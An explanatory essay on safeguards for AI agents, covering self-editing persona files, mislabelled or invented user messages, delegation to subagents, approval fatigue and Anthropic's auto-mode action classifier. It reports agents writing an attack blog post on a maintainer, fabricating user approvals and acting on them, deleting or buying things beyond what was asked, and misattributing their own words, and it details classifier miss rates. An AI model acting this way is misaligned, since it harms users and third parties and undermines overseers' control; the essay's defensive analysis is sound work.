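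When Bots share a computer, one can save a file and another can continue the work without the user copying anything between them. For public research or draft presentations, that convenience is probably worth more than keeping the Bots separate. Bank records and a company's Slack are a poor combination on a shared computer, because a wrong message can't be taken back once colleagues have read it.

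### A persona file that the agent can rewrite

Personal CFO kept its assigned job but posted to the wrong place. OpenClaw, an agent program that people can run on their own machines, raises a different problem because the agent can change its own job description. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user's account of the program, describes seven text files that define how the agent behaves. They cover topics such as its identity, tools and user, and one is called "soul". The agent updates all seven on its own. The user found that the file about him contained a "strategic decision filter" he had never given the agent, though he thought the filter suited him well.

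In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun made the risks of such files widely known. Willison (2026) reports in *12th February 2026* that the agent offered a small code improvement to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him.

The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and shared its persona file, SOUL.md, which Shambaugh reproduces in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". It ended with permission for the agent to edit the file ("This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it."), but the agent was also required to tell the user about any change.

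The evidence doesn't establish that self-editing explains the attack. The operator did not know when two of the more combative lines, about not standing down and about free speech, were added to the file or changed. Many lines read like a model's writing, and OpenClaw's default file includes text inviting the agent to modify it. But several lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, and the operator had a reason to play down his own role.

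Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person posing as an AI wrote it. He thinks the operator probably supplied some of the file and the agent added to it. The post attacked Shambaugh, and he had no record of the agent's activity outside GitHub, but he presents the evidence against his own view fairly.

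The uncertainty is a good reason to keep a history of the file. The only safeguard against unnoticed edits was a sentence asking the agent to report them, and the agent could edit the file containing that sentence. With a dated record of each change, the operator could have answered the question in a minute.

He also barely supervised the agent. By his own account, he sent replies of five to ten words, often telling it to respond without asking him, and did not read the post before it appeared. After the criticism began, he told it to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the post. A better persona file might have made the attack less likely, but requiring approval for blog posts would have given him a chance to stop it whatever the file contained.

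### Checks for anyone who uses personas

The designer should keep the official text of each persona where the agent cannot edit it. If the agent runs on her own machine, she can make the file read-only for the agent's user account. Copes divides a long role into permanent rules, a recurring job and a current assignment, and the same division works well for permissions. The agent can update the current assignment, such as "the Leeds client is on holiday until Monday", but can only suggest changes to the rest. PromptQL handles shared notes similarly on its team plan, where a bot proposes an update and a person reviews it before it takes effect.

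Each change to a role needs a log entry with the date, the old and new wording, and who or what made it. Version control tools record most of this automatically, and a user of a consumer product can paste the role into a dated document. Users should read the actual file rather than ask the agent to recite it, because the agent may leave parts out. When the agent MJ Rathbun published its own SOUL.md, the last several lines were missing.

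To check for separate permissions, she should list the accounts each agent can technically use, whatever the agent is called. For some apps, Grok Bot lets a user label two accounts "work" and "personal", but every Bot can use both, so the labels only help a Bot choose between them. She can test the separation by asking the Bookkeeper to post a harmless word in a client channel. The attempt should fail because the agent has no connection to that channel. If the agent merely declines, only its persona is preventing the post, and a differently worded request might succeed.

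Deleting a persona may also leave its access in place. When a user deletes a Grok Bot, its files and logins can remain on the shared computer. The designer should sign out of those accounts and disconnect any apps that no remaining agent needs.

People who read an agent's messages should be able to tell who wrote them. Grok Bot's Slack connection posts under the user's own name, so colleagues may think Mac wrote a message that came from Chief of Staff. Team Bots, the shared version, have their own names in Slack (SpaceXSI, *Team Bots*, 2026). Copes describes an even clearer label for video meetings, which shows the Bot's name, its owner's first name and that it is transcribing.

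A label the software adds is more reliable than one the model writes, because a model can put "Reviewer:" in front of any sentence and can even treat its own text as the user's. In multi-persona prompting, the finished answer should make clear that a single model played every part. Otherwise a reader could mistake agreement among three personas for agreement among three advisers.

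## Keeping the system's own words apart from the user's instructions

A wrong label does the most harm when it attributes the system's words to the user, because an agent treats the user's messages as permission. If the designer's agent writes "Send it" and then treats those words as hers, it will send the reminder even though she hasn't agreed to it.

The "user" label covers much more than what people type. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) examines one developer's records of 88 conversations with Claude Code. A person plausibly typed only about 2,300 of the 17,305 entries labelled "user". The other 86.7 percent were tool results and ready-made instructions that Claude Code had inserted. The share will differ for other developers, and tool results usually also carry their own marker, but a program that checked only for the "user" label would treat all of these entries as the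 developer's.

### Messages that users did not write

In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes two cases he noticed in late January. In the first, he asked Claude Code to preview an article on his computer and list the five worst typos or errors. Claude found five bad typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied that he had written the message. It then corrected the typos and published the article again.

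In the second case, Claude had not finished a search for cheap flights. It asked whether to search again for the missing routes, then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and adding that he would check those routes himself. Dwyer could easily ask it to continue, so the mistake did little harm.

Dwyer had run coding agents with permission prompts switched off since about June 2025, so the agent could act on the invented message and publish the draft on his website without his approval. Some readers told him to give the agent less access. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) replies that users learn which mistakes to expect from an agent and adjust its access accordingly, but that this fault is of a different kind. The readers' advice was sound, because less access would have kept the draft offline, but following it would not have corrected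 the agent's mistake about who had spoken.

The same article mentions a Reddit user whose agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too", apparently about a server with an expensive Nvidia chip, and then attributed the instruction to the user. It also describes Claude asking "Shall I commit this progress?" and treating its own question as approval.

*Claude Conversation Log* (2026) records an extra step in that last case. On 16 March, the programmer Daniel Janus was using Claude Code to translate a program into another language when Claude asked whether to commit the work so far. Before Janus answered, five automatic notices arrived under the user's label, reporting that background commands had stopped or finished. Claude then wrote, "Yes, go ahead and commit! Great progress," and made the commit. In *Translating non-trivial codebases with Claude*, Janus recalls replying "Continue" and "Yes please"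 during the project, so the invented answer closely resembled his real ones.

This commit probably did no harm, since it only saved work Claude had already done. Claude also announced several later commits in the same session without asking. If the same invented "yes" had followed "Shall I send these reminders?", the reminders would have gone to the designer's clients.

The fault has more time to take effect when the system works unattended. Young reports in *Edward James Young's Shortform* that Claude Code, while monitoring the training of AI models, sometimes wrote itself messages labelled as coming from a human. Some of these messages contained instructions to change how it did the monitoring, and it followed them. Young and a colleague saw this with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

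Another user in that discussion caught the fault in time. Claude had asked whether to commit some work and update a file of standing instructions. When a notice arrived that a subagent had finished, Claude itself wrote a "yes" to both questions, along with a new default setting for future work. The user interrupted and objected, and Claude agreed that the message was not the user's and said it had changed nothing.

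These user reports show that the fault occurs but not how often, because people tend to write about sessions that went wrong and the reports don't count the ones that went right. *Claude Code transcript* includes a session that went right. Claude received an automatic message telling it to push a commit (upload it to the shared project), noted that the user had not approved the push, and waited for an answer.

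### Mislabelled messages or a confused model

Dwyer first blamed the software around the model. He suspected that it labelled Claude's internal reasoning as a message from the user, which would explain why Claude was so sure that he had written it. Software faults of this general kind certainly exist:

- Anthropic fixed a fault in which Claude Code treated scheduled tasks and webhooks, which are automatic messages from other services, as keyboard input. In auto mode, such a message could approve an action that was waiting for the user.
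- A developer who writes as timvisher-dd (2026) traced a fault in a program that connects to Claude. Output from a finished background task stayed in a queue, and the model responded to that output instead of the user's "yes".
- Anthropic also fixed a fault that sent some background agents the message "Continue from where you left off" after every automatic update.

These faults show how software can put the wrong text where the user's message belongs. They don't explain who wrote "Those are all intentional actually", which doesn't read like an automatic notice or ordinary reasoning.

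The other explanation is that the model itself loses track of who said what. Dwyer later added to his article that users had seen similar problems with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. If those reports describe the same fault, a bug in Claude Code can't be the whole cause. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models identify the speaker by writing style, which clearly outweighs the role labels when the two conflict. "Please deploy" sounds like something a user would write, so a model that reads it later could attribute it to the user.

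Dwyer also noted that the fault seemed to appear as a conversation approached the limit of what the model can take in. Janus's case is evidence against a simple version of that idea, because his conversation filled only 23 percent of the available space shortly after the invented approval. It was still long, though, at about 228,000 tokens (words and pieces of words).

Janus's log also supports the second explanation, because it lists the invented "yes" under Claude's name. The software had apparently recorded the author correctly, and Claude acted on the answer anyway. This isn't conclusive, because a saved log may not match exactly what the model received. The five notices probably contributed too. The software put them where Janus's answer belonged, and the model then supplied the missing answer.

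A report about Cursor, another coding tool, is better evidence that the two causes can combine. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user describes an agent that offered several options and then acted on the message "I choose B", which the user had not sent. A member of Cursor's team confirmed two faults. The software sometimes prompted the model to continue after its reply was complete, and the model copied the markers of a user's message into its own output. Together, these faults produced a loop that used up part of the user's allowance. Cursor later said the first fault had become much less common, but it was still tracking the second.

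Anthropic has addressed the problem directly in at least one change, which makes notices about background tasks state that no human input has occurred, so that Claude doesn't act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". Such approvals closely match Janus's case, but the release note gives no cause or frequency. A separate Anthropic account of faults in Claude Code describes a bug that kept removing Claude's earlier reasoning. That bug began on 26 March, according to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, so it can't explain the earlier cases of Dwyer and Janus.

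A commenter on Young's post worries that a model could come to invent permission whenever that would be convenient, for example by writing a message in which the user allows it to skip a difficult test. The commenter gives no evidence that this has happened, but the possibility is a good reason to look first at invented messages that allow something the user had forbidden.

### How a guess becomes an order

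When an orchestrator delegates a task, its instruction serves by design as the user message inside the subagent. The task therefore looks fully authorised there, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

In one of the internal incidents Anthropic has recorded, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project, and it can exist on one programmer's computer, on the team's shared server, or both. Claude listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on the local computer.

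Anthropic describes a single agent. The version below adds a subagent and invents the details, to follow what delegation does to the request.

| Step | Wording | Where the details came from |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes to the orchestrator | "Clean up old branches" | The user, who hasn't said which copies she means or how old is old |
| The orchestrator interprets the request | "Old" means unchanged for 90 days, and the shared server is included | The orchestrator's guesses |
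| The orchestrator writes to the subagent | "Delete every branch on the server that has not changed for 90 days" | The same guesses, now in the form of an order |
| The subagent acts | It deletes 14 branches, including a colleague's unfinished work | The order, which it followed correctly |

The wording becomes more exact at each step, but the user supplied none of the added detail. She might have noticed the orchestrator's guess if it had asked, "Do you mean the ones on the server too?" The subagent has no reason to ask, because its instruction is clear and its conversation doesn't include her original request.

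Anthropic's auto mode checks an instruction when the orchestrator tries to hand it to a subagent. A separate model, called an action classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to allow something the user never requested. If the user asked to "clean up old branches" and the orchestrator orders a subagent to delete branches on the server, the classifier can compare the two instructions and block the handover. Once the subagent is running, the classifier that monitors it may not have the context to make that comparison.

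A second check reviews the subagent's full history when the subagent returns its results. If this check finds a problem, it adds a warning for the orchestrator, but the branches may be gone by then.

The classifier can also misjudge consent. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed about 9 of them (17 percent). With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted consent that didn't cover the action. For instance, it accepted "Clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the code's shared history.

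That 17 percent shows how hard it is to decide what a person's words permit, even when their author is known. It doesn't measure how often Dwyer's fault occurs, because the test did not count invented user messages and the results don't separate handovers from other actions. Anthropic has made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, so many users now depend on it to judge what their words permit.

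### Recording who wrote each instruction

A product should record the author of every instruction separately from the label under which the model receives it. The author also affects how much the text can permit:

| Text in the user's place | Author | What it should permit |
|---|---|---|
| A message the user typed | The user | What her words cover |
| A suggestion she accepted | The model | What the words cover, if she could read them first |
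| A scheduled prompt | Usually the user, at an earlier date | The work she scheduled |
| A tool result or background notice | A program | Nothing |
| An orchestrator's instruction | Another agent | Only what the user's own words already cover |

As with persona labels, the software should write this record and keep it where the agent can't edit it. Anthropic has added an auto mode rule that blocks tampering with the files where Claude Code stores its conversations.

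Separate labels help only if every program that handles the conversation accepts them. Newer versions of Claude Code send some text under a "system" label in the middle of a conversation, according to Syraxius, in *[Bugfix][Anthropic] Normalize Claude Code system messages*. vLLM, a program for running language models, rejected these messages because it expected only "user" or "assistant" labels, so Syraxius proposed a fix.

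On 4 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed how Claude Code handles text that a mod, an add-on to the program, attaches when the user submits a prompt. That text now stays in the user's turn instead of going out as a system message. Claude can write mods itself, so the user's turn may contain text that Claude wrote, and a good record would have to distinguish the mod's text from the user's within a single turn.

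A perfect record of who wrote each message doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Janus's log had the correct author for the invented approval, but Claude still made the commit. The software that runs the agent's tools should check the record before it allows an action, rather than rely on the model to work out who wrote what.

### Passing on the user's own words

An orchestrator should send the user's request to the subagent word for word, with its own interpretation below it under a separate heading. The subagent in the example would then see "Clean up old branches" above the order to delete everything unchanged for 90 days, and could notice that the user mentioned neither the server nor the 90 days.

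The software can copy the original message automatically, which is safer than asking the orchestrator to quote it. But the last message may not be enough. If the designer writes "Send the reminder", the relevant limit may be in an August message that gave the client until the end of October. Copying her whole correspondence would include that limit, but would also give the subagent private information it doesn't need. A reasonable compromise is to attach a short list of standing limits, in her own words, to every handover.

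Passing on the user's exact words also doesn't clarify a vague request. A subagent that receives "Clean up old branches" may make the same guess as the orchestrator, so someone still has to ask her what she means before deleting any branches.

### Taking consent outside the conversation

For actions that need approval, the software should accept a yes only through a control the model can't write to, such as a button or a key. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* describes this arrangement for developers who build applications around Claude. The application shows the user a permission request or a clarifying question and returns her decision. In one example, the user types "y" to allow an action, and the application treats any other input as a refusal. A "Yes, go ahead" that Claude wrote in the conversation would not have counted as an answer here.

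Other software may still be able to interfere with the control. On 9 November, Anthropic changed cloud sessions in Cowork so that a hook, a script that runs automatically after a tool call, can no longer replace the user's answer to a question or the text of a plan before Claude reads it. In the same release, Anthropic made Claude Code reject certain answers from a surrounding application if they set an undocumented timeout field. The field's name suggests that the user is away from the keyboard and so has not consented to the answer.

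That release also raised from 10 to 20 the number of messages a session in Claude's desktop app can send to the user's other sessions before it waits for her to type again. Letting only a person's typing reset the limit is a sensible way to use the distinction between the user's words and the system's, but the higher limit lets sessions instruct each other for longer before anyone has to be there.

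A control like this protects only the actions that go through it. Dwyer had switched off his permission prompts, so Claude could publish without asking him first.

### Treating a question as a question

Anthropic's classifier treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to make the change. The same rule should apply to questions from the agent. After the agent asks "Shall I commit this progress?", the commit should stay blocked until the user answers, no matter how many notices arrive first.

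People often phrase requests as questions, so a strict rule against acting on questions will cause some needless delays. If the designer writes "Could you file this receipt?", she wants the agent to file it, and she can easily reverse a mistake. "Could we add a late fee?" is more likely to be a real question, and the agent should explain the options and wait. When the wording is ambiguous, the agent can decide based on how harmful a wrong action would be, as it would for work it starts unasked.

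### Restarting sessions and checking the log

When one user's agent entered a loop, Cursor's team advised the user to stop it and start a new chat. The new chat doesn't contain the invented messages, so the model can't go on treating them as the user's. Starting over also helps if long conversations make the fault more likely, but Janus's case occurred with most of the context window still free, so a short session isn't necessarily safe.

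A restart can also lose limits the user actually set. The user should copy these over in her own words instead of asking the model for a summary, because a summary could present one of the model's guesses as something "the user wants".

To find invented approvals after the fact, a reviewer has to compare the agent's log with an independent record of what the user typed and clicked. Claude Code can log the model's responses alongside the user's prompts, which gives an organisation part of what it needs for this comparison. The reviewer should start with actions that sent, deleted or published something, find the message that allowed each one, and check whether that message appears in the record of the user's input. Asking the agent is a poor substitute. Dwyer's agent told him he had written the message, while the agent in Young's discussion disowned its message only after the user objected.

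This comparison could also give a team the rate of invented approvals, which the public reports lack. If a reviewer checks a random sample of 300 approvals and finds a matching input for every one, the team can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. An agent that acts on 1,000 approvals a month could still invent several of them. The comparison comes too late to prevent harm, so the software should match the approval to the user's input before the agent messages a client or deletes anything on a shared server.

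## Placing approvals where people actually review

The usual safeguard for an agent is the permission prompt, a request that the user approve one action before it runs. It protects her only if she notices when she should refuse. A record of her clicks can prove that she approved an action, but not that she read the request.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, up from the 93 percent it had reported in March. But when Claude presented a plan, a sequence of intended steps for the user to approve before work began, they rejected it 39 percent of the time.

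Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. By June, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Anthropic suspects approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many permission prompts. That is plausible for people who answer dozens or hundreds a day in the middle of other work, but the approval rate alone doesn't establish it. If 3 in every 100 requests deserve a refusal, a careful reviewer who refuses exactly those three and a careless one who refuses three at random both approve 97 percent.

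The figure for plans also doesn't prove that users read them more closely, because a plan contains many choices and a user may object to any of them. If a user found each choice acceptable 97 percent of the time, and a plan contained 16 unrelated choices, she would object to something in 39 percent of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). She could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures while always reading with the same care. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes while they are still easy to make.

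*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make approval decisions, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An agent that treats a long run of approvals as evidence of what the user wants may therefore be learning from approvals the user barely thought about.

Approval requests sometimes contain too little information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which the user can't discover by reading the request more carefully.

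Changes in the same person's behaviour over time are better evidence of fatigue. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4 percent in their latest, while comments on particular lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone.

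Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals: reviewers had learned to trust the agents for good reason, growing backlogs had pushed them towards approval, or they had stopped looking closely. Yu and colleagues favour the last explanation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would also need fewer comments, and they did not directly measure whether the agents' code had improved.

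### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Testing whether people notice dangerous requests requires knowing in advance which requests are dangerous. Anthropic ran such a test through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers. They worked in a test environment and knew that they were in a coding study and being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

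The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode's action classifier, which blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic published both totals and the number of commands that only one side blocked. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
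| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that if a refusal from either check had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers added little because they caught only 5 percent of the commands the classifier allowed, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked.

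The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because the testers were already missing about 83 percent of dangerous commands near the start.

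With more than a thousand testers, chance is a minor concern. The 95 percent confidence interval for their result runs from about 12 to 16 percent. The larger problem is how far the result applies elsewhere. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. A freelance designer who sees her oldest client's name in a request has much more reason to stop. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

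Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused or the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. An approver that refused everything would have scored 100 percent on this test. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve even an obviously dangerous request, but it doesn't establish that reviewers in general catch only one in seven.

### Harm in real sessions

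Anthropic's second comparison used real work sessions from May and June 2026. The company's safety pipeline had flagged the sessions for review, and all came from accounts that allow the company to use their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that rated 7 or higher in severity, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 percent. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

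These sessions at least involved people's own projects. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The grader was also a model run by the company, not an independent reviewer.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison could reverse if all sessions were counted. Suppose, with invented rates, that the pipeline flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions. In 100,000 sessions of each kind, it would flag 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, 72 of them with serious harm. Auto mode would then be slightly worse overall. Nothing suggests that the flagging was this uneven, but without the real rates, the comparison can't show that auto mode reduces harm across all sessions.

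### People do better in other studies

Reviewers were much more careful in two independent studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling.

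People who reviewed all 18 actions individually blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching ones. In another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. That group blocked 53.9 percent. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 therefore didn't make people noticeably better at refusing, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

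Several things could explain the gap between 59.6 and 13.6 percent. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands, and more than a third of the requests were overreach, which regularly reminded them that refusing might be right. Some approvals also weren't clearly mistakes. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 allowed the public post.

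The content of the request also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and tool are permitted and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can discover the problem only by connecting the request with an earlier step.

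The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats:

| What the request contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
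| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last format, a sentence above the buttons explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the summary itself is less certain. After adjustment, people approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the summary than with the log, but the 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more.

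Better approval requests take longer to answer. The median decision took about 17 seconds longer with the fullest format than with the short description, which adds up to 28 minutes over 100 requests. A user can spare the time for five requests a day but probably not for a hundred, so better requests are practical only if there are fewer of them.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode reduces the number of approval requests by sorting actions into three groups. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions run without review, as do any that match the user's narrower standing permissions. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. Shell commands, web requests, connections to other services and instructions to subagents go to the classifier.

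As with handovers to subagents, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic also withholds the agent's tool results. This keeps out any instructions hidden in a web page or file, but removes useful facts too. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or invented it.

The review has two stages:

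1. A fast check answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action, and leans towards blocking. Most actions pass and run immediately.
2. If the fast check objects, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

The classifier first compares the action with more than twenty default rules, which cover risks such as mass deletion and sending internal data outside. It then checks for exceptions and for what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user writes "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block this, because the user never identified that job and it may belong to somebody else.

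When an action is blocked, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method without working around the refusal. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask. A person is then asked to decide when something has visibly gone wrong, and is more likely to pay attention than at the fiftieth routine request.

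The classifier isn't fully independent of the agent. Willison reports in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, even when the agent used another model. Models from the same company tend to share errors, so the classifier may miss some of the agent's mistakes.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions of Claude Code, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) found in November that this was true on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The tester experiment and the session data cover only Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that handles someone's correspondence.

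### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published results from its own employees' use of Claude Code. The classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. The 17 percent miss rate mentioned earlier comes from 52 overreaching actions in the same evaluation.

The fast check alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary actions but missed only about 7 percent of the overreaching ones. Adding the second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more overreaching actions through.

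The 52 cases are also hard to use for a comparison with people, because Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore includes dangers that a human reviewer did catch. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

The classifier did far worse on deliberately vague requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, extent or risk was not. Claude took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81 percent of those it should have stopped. More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. Among the 160 it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3 percent of the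 unsafe actions and blocked 31.9 percent of the acceptable ones.

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent because they tested a different workload. They deliberately chose hard cases, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project it is protecting. But people often give vague instructions, so the result is still a good reason to settle the target and extent of a task before the agent starts.

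### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, and 10 of them are dangerous. Reviewers who perform like Anthropic's testers would catch about one (10 × 0.136). A classifier that misses 17 percent of dangerous actions would catch about eight (10 × 0.83) and wrongly block about 40 of the other 9,990 (9,990 × 0.004).

Because dangerous actions are so rare, only about 8 of the classifier's 48 blocks would be justified. A person who had to review every block might soon start to dismiss them, which is a reason for the agent to try a safer method first. But 48 interruptions are still far fewer than 10,000 permission prompts, which would take almost 14 hours to answer at 5 seconds each.

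The example is only illustrative, because its rates come from different people, different actions and different definitions of danger. The testers saw obviously dangerous commands, while the classifier's 83 percent comes from 52 subtler cases at one company. Other studies give very different answers:

| Approver and source of the rate | Share caught | Dangerous actions caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
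| People, Anthropic's experiment | 13.6% | About 1 |
| People given a short description, Hossain and colleagues | 45.0% | 4 or 5 |
| People approving each action, Yan | 59.6% | About 6 |
| Classifier, Anthropic's 52 cases | 83% | About 8 |
| Auto mode on vague requests, Ji and colleagues | 19.0% | About 2 |

Either people or the classifier can look better, depending on which rows a reader compares. Anthropic's experiment is the best evidence for a direct comparison because it is the only source here that tested both on the same commands. The classifier is very probably the better guard against clearly dangerous shell commands in a long coding session, but the evidence doesn't justify removing the person when there are only a few plainly worded requests about someone's own affairs.

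### A purchase that needed no approval

Even an attentive user can't refuse a request they never receive. Mint reports that Annica Benning, a communications professional, had returned a swimsuit and asked her agent, made by the startup Instinct, for alternatives. The agent picked one and replied with an approval link. She says she didn't approve the purchase, but an email confirmed that the agent had bought a bikini, and she couldn't cancel the order.

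Benning's explanation is that the agent sends an approval link for anything it buys with a credit card, and this purchase used store credit. If she is right, approval depended on how the agent paid, but she cared about whether it bought something. The agent also booked a restaurant for an evening when she had other plans, which exposed her to a no-show fee of $50 per person. A rule requiring approval for all purchases might not have covered that booking, since making a reservation costs nothing.

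Auto mode had a similar gap in the test by Ji and colleagues. When a command that the classifier would have reviewed wasn't available, the agent got the same result by editing a file, which needed no review. The remedy in both cases is to define an approval by the result of the action. For example, "ask before you commit me to any cost" covers store credit and bookings with a cancellation fee, which "ask before you charge my card" would miss.

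### Comparing the methods

Permission prompts and classifiers are only two of the ways to control what an agent does:

| Method | Suited to | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Rare actions whose full effect fits in the request | Danger in a long run of routine requests |
| Plan approval | A wrong goal, target or extent, before work begins | Steps the agent adds or changes later |
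| Action classifier | Large numbers of actions | Actions covered only by vague permission, and actions it never reviews |
| Fixed prohibitions | Tools, files or recipients the agent never needs | Other routes to the same result |
| Reversible workspace | Mistakes in files and drafts | Payments, messages and anything else that leaves the workspace |

Plan approval comes at a natural pause, when the user is still thinking about the goal and can correct several later actions at once. The case for it rests mostly on this reasoning, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were bad or how many bad plans users approved. Its experiment tested permission prompts but not plans. A plan also has to be specific enough for the user to check, such as a list of clients and amounts, because "Chase late payers" leaves the agent as much freedom as the original request.

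Ordinary software enforces a fixed prohibition, so the rule gives the same answer every time. Willison is unconvinced by AI protections against malicious instructions because they are "non-deterministic by nature", according to a quotation in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. The newsletter recommends combining fixed rules with AI safeguards by placing hard limits around a classifier. Claude Code allows this because it applies a user's rules to deny an action, or always ask about it, before the classifier evaluates the action.

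However, many sensible rules are too subtle to handle this way. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files with the product's built-in controls. An automated estimate found matching controls for 16.6 percent of the rules, but the true share is probably much lower, since only about 35 percent of the matches held up against human labels. Software can block a particular folder, but "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains. The designer can block an email address, but not "clients to whom I have promised more time".

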